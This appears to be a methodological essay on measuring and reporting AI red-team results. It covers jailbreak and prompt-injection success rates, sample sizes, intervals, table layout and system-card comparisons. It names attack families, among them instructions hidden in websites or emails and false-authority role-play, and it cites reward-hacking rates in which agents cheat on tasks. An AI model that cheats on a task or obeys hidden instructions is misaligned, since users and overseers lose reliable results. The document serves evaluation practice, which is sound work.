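Researchers often rank attacks and defences on sets that are larger than the invented one but still small for the purpose. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that commonly used jailbreak datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that papers often use only a subset, sometimes as few as 40 or 50. With 75 successes in 150 prompts, the 95% interval runs from 42% to 58%. By the sample-size formula, the smallest difference that two separate groups of 50 prompts can reliably detect near a 50% success rate is about 28 percentage points. With two groups of 500, it is about 9 points.

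Even large laboratories run into this limit. Beyer and colleagues calculate that key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI would have been inconclusive at the 5% level if the paper had used only public datasets. OpenAI also had larger internal datasets, but outsiders need the public ones to compare their own methods with OpenAI's.

When each paper picks its own subset of prompts, readers also can't pair the results prompt by prompt. They have to compare two overall rates, which takes more data. Differences in software add further variation. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack, GCG, on one Llama model with several reasonable choices of prompt format, character filter and numerical precision, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Two papers could therefore report a 14-point gap between equally effective methods.

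Beyer and colleagues also give reasons to use small datasets. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model computations per prompt, and academic groups don't have the resources to run them on thousands of prompts. Small sets also let researchers test new ideas quickly, and they are adequate when the effect is large. One earlier study needed only 50 prompts to show convincingly that attacks adapted to a particular model can reach very high success rates. This is consistent with the sample-size table, where about a dozen attacks per family can separate 25% from 75%.

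Few authors test whether the differences they report exceed chance. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success*, looked through 40 papers on the safety of language models and found statistical methods in four. On a stricter count they would exclude two of these, which used statistics for other purposes, leaving 5%. Even 5% may be too high, because the remaining two papers reported precision and recall, which describe a classifier's accuracy and don't test whether two success rates differ. The 40 papers date from 2022 to 2025 and may not be representative, so the share could be higher now.

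Some published differences are so large that a formal test would hardly matter. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the press release for FAR.AI's comparison of four models, breaks the results down by search method. Random combinations of known techniques produced 63 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 tries on Grok 4.5 and 18 in 1,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the tries were unrelated, the two rates would be about five standard errors apart. Many of the tries shared components, but the design effect would have to be almost 7 to make the difference statistically insignificant. Attacks designed by experts also succeeded more often against Grok, with 385 successes in 500, than against Gemini, with 231 in 500.

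FAR.AI's results can't rank the other two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because neither had a universal jailbreak. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a formula for how much repeated failures should shift the odds between two possible attack success rates. If a model's true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 458 independent attacks in a row must fail to reduce the odds of the higher rate by a factor of ten.

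Large numbers of attempts can also support a ranking of mechanisms, if the reader knows what the rates are percentages of. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* covers a 2025 competition with 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material such as websites or emails, succeeded 27.1% of the time, against 5.7% for direct ones. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But only about 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded overall. This is lower than both rates, so they can't be percentages of all the attempts, and part of the gap could reflect differences between the scenarios in which people used each mechanism.

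### Near-ties in a 2026 tracker

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests with 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats on a task to get a good result. It involves no attacks, but it raises the same question of how many tests a ranking needs. The tracker lists rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, each averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test repeats each variant of a scenario five times.

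A gap of 0.3 points in an average over 25 scenarios equals 7.5 points in one scenario, so the two models would have tied if Sol had cheated that much less often in a single scenario. The launch announcement by Gray Swan (2026) gives 0.7% as the lowest rate for any model, so the published figures differ by a third of the gap between Astra and Sol.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, by contrast, cheated in 62.8% of runs. Even if the 25 scenarios provided no more information than 25 single runs, the margin of error would be about 19 points, and Flash would still be clearly worse than Astra. The tracker's data are therefore enough to distinguish the two ends of its reward-hacking ranking, but not to determine the order of neighbouring models.

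The prompt injection results show a similar pattern. iAfrica reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon least often, 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL most often, 94.3% of the time. Separating 2.3% from 2.5% with 80% power would take about 92,000 independent tests of each model. Pairing would reduce that number, but a buyer has little reason to care about a 0.2-point difference.

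### Conditions for a ranking claim

A team that wants to claim one mechanism works better than another should name the comparison before seeing the results. Red-teamers may object that they are looking for unexpected weaknesses and that this rule gives their best discoveries a lower status, but they can still report a surprise immediately as something to investigate. If the surprise is an apparent gap between 25% and 50%, about 55 new attacks in each family would be enough to test it, and the resulting estimate would not depend on the lucky results that first suggested the gap.

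Ranking the families also requires enough unrelated attacks in each to detect the smallest difference that would change a decision. This is often impractical. A developer with two weeks until release can't write 300 attacks by hand, but still has to choose what to repair first. The developer can start with the family that has the worst estimated consequences without claiming a ranking, and the report can state that the order is uncertain.

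The difference should then pass an exact or permutation test that accounts for every comparison the team made. There is a serious argument against such strictness in safety work, because missing a real weakness can do far more harm than investigating a false one. With 150 attacks per family, correcting for fifteen comparisons cuts the chance of detecting a difference between rates of 25% and 40% from 80% to about 45%. The team should therefore apply the correction only to the claim that one mechanism is better, and still report the counts for every family so that a developer can act on weaker evidence.

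Requiring every comparison to match the two families' goals and budgets, and to check the judge on both, is harder to defend. A mechanism may be dangerous because of something that matching removes. For example, gradual escalation needs several messages, so a version limited to one message would be a different attack. Beyer and colleagues suggest fixing either the attacker's budget or the success rate when comparing methods. The team could give each mechanism the same hours or money and claim only that one works better at that budget.

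Even so, a high success rate may not be what the reader needs. Kaur points out that an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models can't help a tester distinguish them. Such an attack would top a ranking by success rate but wouldn't help anyone decide which model to release. Anyone who claims that one attack "works better" than another should therefore specify what it is better at.

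Finally, the claim should name the models, versions and protocol it covers. Such a narrow claim can quickly go out of date. Gray Swan's tracker lists five models with dates between 10 and 18 November 2026 alone. A team with a fixed budget may therefore learn more by running a moderate number of attacks on several models than by measuring one model very precisely. If role-play beats encoded text on all six unrelated models tested, the same coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of 0.03. Six models from one developer, or trained on similar data, would count as fewer than six independent results.

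## Laying out the table

Most readers will see the table but not the log behind it. Here is a poor table for the sixty attacks, with invented family results added for model B.

| Family | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False authority | 50% | 25% |
| Gradual escalation | 43% | 29% |
| Hidden instructions | 38% | 13% |
| Role-play | 25% | 15% |
| Encoded text | 10% | 0% |
| Translation | 0% | 0% |

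If the team also coloured the cells from dark red at 50% to green at 0%, a reader would conclude that false authority is the main threat and translation is harmless. Every percentage is correct, but the set supports neither conclusion. Model B's two zeros also look the same, although one comes from ten attacks and the other from three.

### Rebuilding it column by column

The most important fix is to write *k* of *n* in every cell, such as 2 of 4 rather than only 50%, because readers can calculate the percentage from the counts but can't recover the counts from the percentage alone.

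The caption should then name the unit, here "attacks, each run once". If the team had run each attack ten times, the table would also need a count of attempts.

A column for distinct ideas shows how varied the attacks counted in *n* are. For example, the ten encoded attacks might use four ciphers with different goals, while the three translation attacks might use one approach in three languages. Without this column, readers might treat the ten encoded attacks as ten separate pieces of evidence.

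The interval belongs in every row, including the smallest, because readers will do the division themselves.

The last column shows whether each row's result describes only the attacks tested or estimates results for similar attacks. This team decided before testing that a row needs at least ten distinct attack ideas to count as an estimate. That threshold is a convention, and all six families' results would count as descriptions under the US health agency's rules.

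Finally, the team should fix the order of the rows before it has any results. Sorting by rate would turn the table into a ranking. Alphabetical order is the easiest to defend, but ordering by the expected severity of a success is more useful if the team rated severity in advance. Either way, each family stays in the same place in next year's table.

**Successful attacks by family. Unit: attacks, each run once against each model.**

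| Family | Distinct ideas | Model A | 95% interval | Model B | 95% interval | Read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | 4 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | Description |
| False authority | 2 | 2 of 4 | 15–85% | 1 of 4 | 5–70% | Description |
| Gradual escalation | 4 | 3 of 7 | 16–75% | 2 of 7 | 8–64% | Description |
| Hidden instructions | 10 | 6 of 16 | 18–61% | 2 of 16 | 3–36% | Estimate |
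| Role-play | 11 | 5 of 20 | 11–47% | 3 of 20 | 5–36% | Estimate |
| Translation | 1 | 0 of 3 | 0–56% | 0 of 3 | 0–56% | Description |
| All families | 32 | 17 of 60 (28%) | 19–41% | 8 of 60 (13%) | 7–24% | Estimate |

A note below the table should give the model versions, the dates, the judge and the rule for the last column. It should also identify the intervals as Wilson intervals, which treat the attacks as unrelated and are too narrow where attacks share an idea. Finally, it should report that nine attacks worked on A alone and none on B alone, because the columns don't show this paired result.

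A row for plain requests, sent without any attack, can also be useful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* includes one. On the model Vicuna, the Qwen3 judge counted 12 of 50 plain requests as successes, compared with 16 of 50 for the nested-fiction attack. Without that row, a reader might attribute all 16 successes to the attack.

### Zeros, blanks and totals

Suppose the team adds a model C that can't open documents. The sixteen hidden-instruction attacks can't run on it, so that cell should read "not tested: no document access". A blank or a dash would be ambiguous, and a zero would wrongly suggest that the model resisted the attacks. If an attack ran but the judge couldn't reach a verdict, the team should report that separately, for example as "2 of 15, one undecided".

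Untested cells also affect the totals. Model C's total covers only 44 attacks, so it is not comparable with a total of 17 of 60. On the same 44 attacks, model A's result is 11 and model B's is 6.

Any total depends on how many attacks the team wrote in each family. Role-play and hidden instructions make up 36 of the 60 attacks. Giving every family equal weight leaves model A at 28% here, but it could change the figure considerably in another set, so the team should state in the caption how it calculated the total.

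When several variants of an attack pursue the same goals, a table needs a different kind of total, because adding up the variants' successes counts some goals more than once. Maple and colleagues end the rows and columns of their grid with the share of requests for which at least one variant succeeded. In their summary, they print the count beside the percentage, as in "85.0% (85/100)".

### Merging small families

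A team may merge small families if it planned to before testing, the families share something relevant, and nobody would act on them separately. Encoded text and translation might qualify, since both disguise the request. Together they have 1 success in 13 attacks against model A, with an interval of 1% to 33%.

That interval is much narrower than translation's own 0% to 56%, but nearly all the additional information comes from encoded text, so it would mislead a reader who cares about translation. The row's label should therefore list its parts, as in "Disguised requests (10 encoded, 3 translated)".

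Merging can also hide a weakness that appears under only one condition. In one row of the grid by Maple and colleagues, the encoding attack succeeded on 28% of requests when the target saw one worked example and on none when it saw two or more. The average over all six settings in that row is under 5%. A team should never combine small families into a catch-all "other" row to reach a minimum count.

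### Tables, dots and heat maps

If a family has only three attacks, a table entry of "0 of 3" makes it clear how little evidence there is. But patterns are hard to see in a large table, so teams often add a chart.

One common chart shows each rate as a dot and its interval as a line. Translation would have a dot at 0% and a line reaching 56%. The chart shows the uncertainty well, but the least informative families get the longest lines, so they attract the most attention. Making the dots larger for families with more attacks helps somewhat.

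Heat maps colour each cell by its rate, which works well when every cell contains the same large number of results. With fifty goals in every cell, one changed verdict moves a rate by two points, and the shade hardly changes. With three translation attacks, one changed verdict moves the rate by 33 points. A cell with no successes in three attacks also gets the same colour as one with none in three hundred. A team that wants a heat map should print the counts in each cell and grey out any cell with fewer results than the team's minimum.

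This set is small enough that the team can plot each attack individually. In this chart, ● marks an attack that worked on both models, ◐ one that worked only on model A, and ○ one that worked on neither.

| Family | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Encoded text | ◐○○○○○○○○○ |
| False authority | ●◐○○ |
| Gradual escalation | ●●◐○○○○ |
| Hidden instructions | ●●◐◐◐◐○○○○○○○○○○ |
| Role-play | ●●●◐◐○○○○○○○○○○○○○○○ |
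| Translation | ○○○ |

Readers can see the size of each family without a number, and the chart includes the paired comparison that two columns of rates would omit. The chart becomes impractical at a few hundred attacks.

### Where the three views would differ

All three views can accept the column of counts. They disagree about what to print next to it.

| View | False authority, model A | Translation, model A | Further tables |
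|---|---|---|---|
| Break results down | 2 of 4 (50%, interval 15–85%) | 0 of 3 (0%, interval 0–56%) | Results by topic and scenario |
| Counts and cases | 2 of 4, with an account of the more serious success | 0 of 3, with the languages tried | None |
| Estimate together | 2 of 4, pooled estimate 35% (13–60%) | 0 of 3, pooled estimate 22% (5–47%) | The same estimates under other priors |

Of the three, the pooled version is the easiest to misread. A reader who sees "22%" beside translation may think the team observed some successes, so the heading should say "model estimate" and the counts should come first. The version with cases is the most useful to an engineer fixing a problem, but of little use to a buyer comparing two products. As a compromise, the rebuilt table above has the counts and intervals, and the team can add cases or pooled estimates in an appendix.

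### Wording the findings

Even a careful table can end up under a careless sentence. These pairs cover the four results that people are most likely to quote.

| Result | The data support | The data do not support |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | "Two of the four false-authority attacks succeeded against model A." | "False-authority attacks succeed half the time against model A." |
| 0 of 3 | "None of the three translation attacks succeeded, which is too few to show that the model resists them." | "Model A resists translation attacks." |
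| The leading family | "False authority had the highest observed rate, but the set is too small to rank the families." | "False authority is the most effective attack on model A." |
| Model A against model B | "Of the same sixty attacks, 17 succeeded against A and 8 against B, and none worked on B alone." | "Model B is twice as safe as model A." |

Much of the difference is in the tense. "Succeeded" describes what happened in the test, while "succeed" is a claim about attacks in general.

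Developers sometimes word such findings well. After GPT-6 Astra made no attacks on the decoy services planted in one test, OpenAI wrote that this didn't establish that the model would respect every boundary in real settings, and noted that the test included only two decoys. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's election-integrity results as slightly lower than its predecessor's "but within the margin of error". This wording is fair as long as readers don't take it to mean that the two models are equal.

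### System cards in 2026

Developers publish much of their red-teaming in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In the table below, we check six results from two of these cards, for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026).

| Result | Numerator | Denominator | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prompt injection in coding, by scenario | 13 | 40 | Scenario with at least one success in 200 attempts |
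| Anthropic, the same test, by attempt | Only as 0.56% | 8,000, by multiplication | Attempt |
| Anthropic, malicious coding requests | Only as 89.00% refused | 610, by multiplication | Run |
| OpenAI, fixed jailbreak prompts | Only as a share refused | Not in the description of the set | Prompt |
| OpenAI, adversarial workplace tasks | Only as percentages | Not given | Not defined |
| OpenAI, external prompt injection benchmark | Only as 8.5% | 1,810 attacks, but the rate is an average over an unstated number of behaviours | Behaviour, with 15 attempts |

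Reporting results by both scenario and attempt, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 does, can change what readers conclude. When Anthropic switched on an additional safeguard for Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of coding scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. In the computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts. Readers who saw only that rate could not have known that all of the successes, about 15, came from one of the 14 scenarios.

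A percentage is not enough without the counts behind it. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each and reported that Opus 5 refused 89.00%. No whole number of refusals in 610 runs gives that percentage, since 542 would be 88.85% and 543 would be 89.02%. Anthropic may have excluded some runs or averaged over different settings, but readers have to guess because the counts are missing.

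Anthropic also prints the best score in each column in bold and underlines the second best, with a note in the captions that this ignores the margin of error. The formatting implies a ranking that may not hold once the margin of error is considered, so it would be better to leave out the bold type.

OpenAI prints a 95% interval beside each result for its fixed jailbreak prompts, while Anthropic's prompt injection tables have no intervals. However, OpenAI's workplace table gives 64 percentages and no counts. Astra's rate of service disruption is 0.0% without a policy telling it when to ask the user for approval and 0.3% with one, and the difference could be a single incident.

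The two companies also score in opposite directions, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* explained when comparing two earlier cards. Anthropic reports the rate at which attacks succeed, while OpenAI often reports the rate at which the model withstands them. On one of OpenAI's tests, the attack success rate fell roughly eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%, but the change looks small when reported as a rise in robustness from 96.23% to 99.79%.

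Results from the same benchmark are not necessarily comparable. Both cards use a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan and report the chance of a success within 15 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic reports 20.0% and OpenAI reports 27.0%. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI used 1,810 from the first and second quarters. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% therefore come from different sets of attacks.

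### Kaur's reporting template

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes a minimum template for red-team tests that found no successes. Developers would complete it for each category of harm and each model before using the result in a safety case. It has 22 fields, which fall roughly into four groups:

- what the team tested: the harm, the method of attack and the unit that counts as one trial
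- the counts: exact *n* and *k*, responses per prompt, the correlation between related results and the effective number of attacks
- the strength of the evidence: upper bounds with and without a correction for related attacks, the smallest effect the test could detect, and how often the method succeeds against models known to be unsafe or safe
- the conclusion: which claim the result supports, and how far it extends to real use and to new kinds of attack

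For the three translation attacks, the second group would show *n* = 3, *k* = 0 and one response per attack. The simple upper bound is 63%, and on Kaur's scale of claims, the result supports only that bound. The next claim up, that the result halves the odds that the true rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, requires 138 independent attacks without a success.

Kaur says that laboratories already have the data for every field, which seems too optimistic, since hardly any of them report how often their methods succeed against a model known to be unsafe. The template would also be too long for a small set, since six families and two models would require 264 entries. A small team could complete the first two groups and the simple bound for each family, and fill in the remaining fields only for results that will go into a safety case.

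Few developers have published even the basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the latest from May 2025, Kaur found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a rate of harm. None of the disclosures reported how related the trials were. She plans to publish the full audit separately, so outsiders can't yet check how she counted. Anthropic's "13/40" gives both numbers, so at least one developer now reports exact counts for some results.

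### Releasing one row per attack

However well a team designs its table, other people will want to group the attacks differently. The team can let them do so by publishing a file with one row per attack and no attack text. Each row needs:

- codes for the attack, its underlying idea, its goal and its author
- the family, topic, scenario and severity
- whether the attack came from the first round or followed up on an earlier success
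- for each model, the number of attempts and successes, and whether a person checked the verdict

A reader who considers false authority a kind of role-play could combine the two categories and get 7 of 24 for model A. A statistician could fit a pooled model with a different prior. Readers could also use the file to pair the two models' results on each attack, which the totals don't allow.

Gray Swan releases results from its tracker under a Creative Commons licence that lets others examine and cite the data. Red teams have to be more careful, because attackers can use a row that combines a mechanism, a topic and a high success rate to work out where to look. They can use broader topic labels or delay publishing the row until the developer has fixed the weakness. Outsiders can't check the labels and verdicts without the text, but a trusted third party could check a sample.

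### A short form

Seven columns, a long note and a data file are too much for most readers. An executive deciding whether to delay a release may read only a few lines, and journalists will quote a single figure. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, for example, gives the models' cheating rates without any intervals. If a result is stated carefully only in a large table, people will probably repeat it without the qualifications.

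The team should therefore write the short version itself and put the counts in the sentence, where they are harder to lose:

"We wrote sixty attacks in six families and ran each once against both models. Seventeen succeeded against model A and eight against model B; nine worked on A alone and none on B alone. The families are too small to rank. The most serious successful attack gave the attacker another customer's address, and it worked in 18 of 20 further attempts."

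This takes about sixty words, and the chart of individual attacks fits beneath it. Developers could do the same in their announcements. In a post about preparing Astra for release, OpenAI wrote that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That sentence left out the number of requests, which would have added only a few words.
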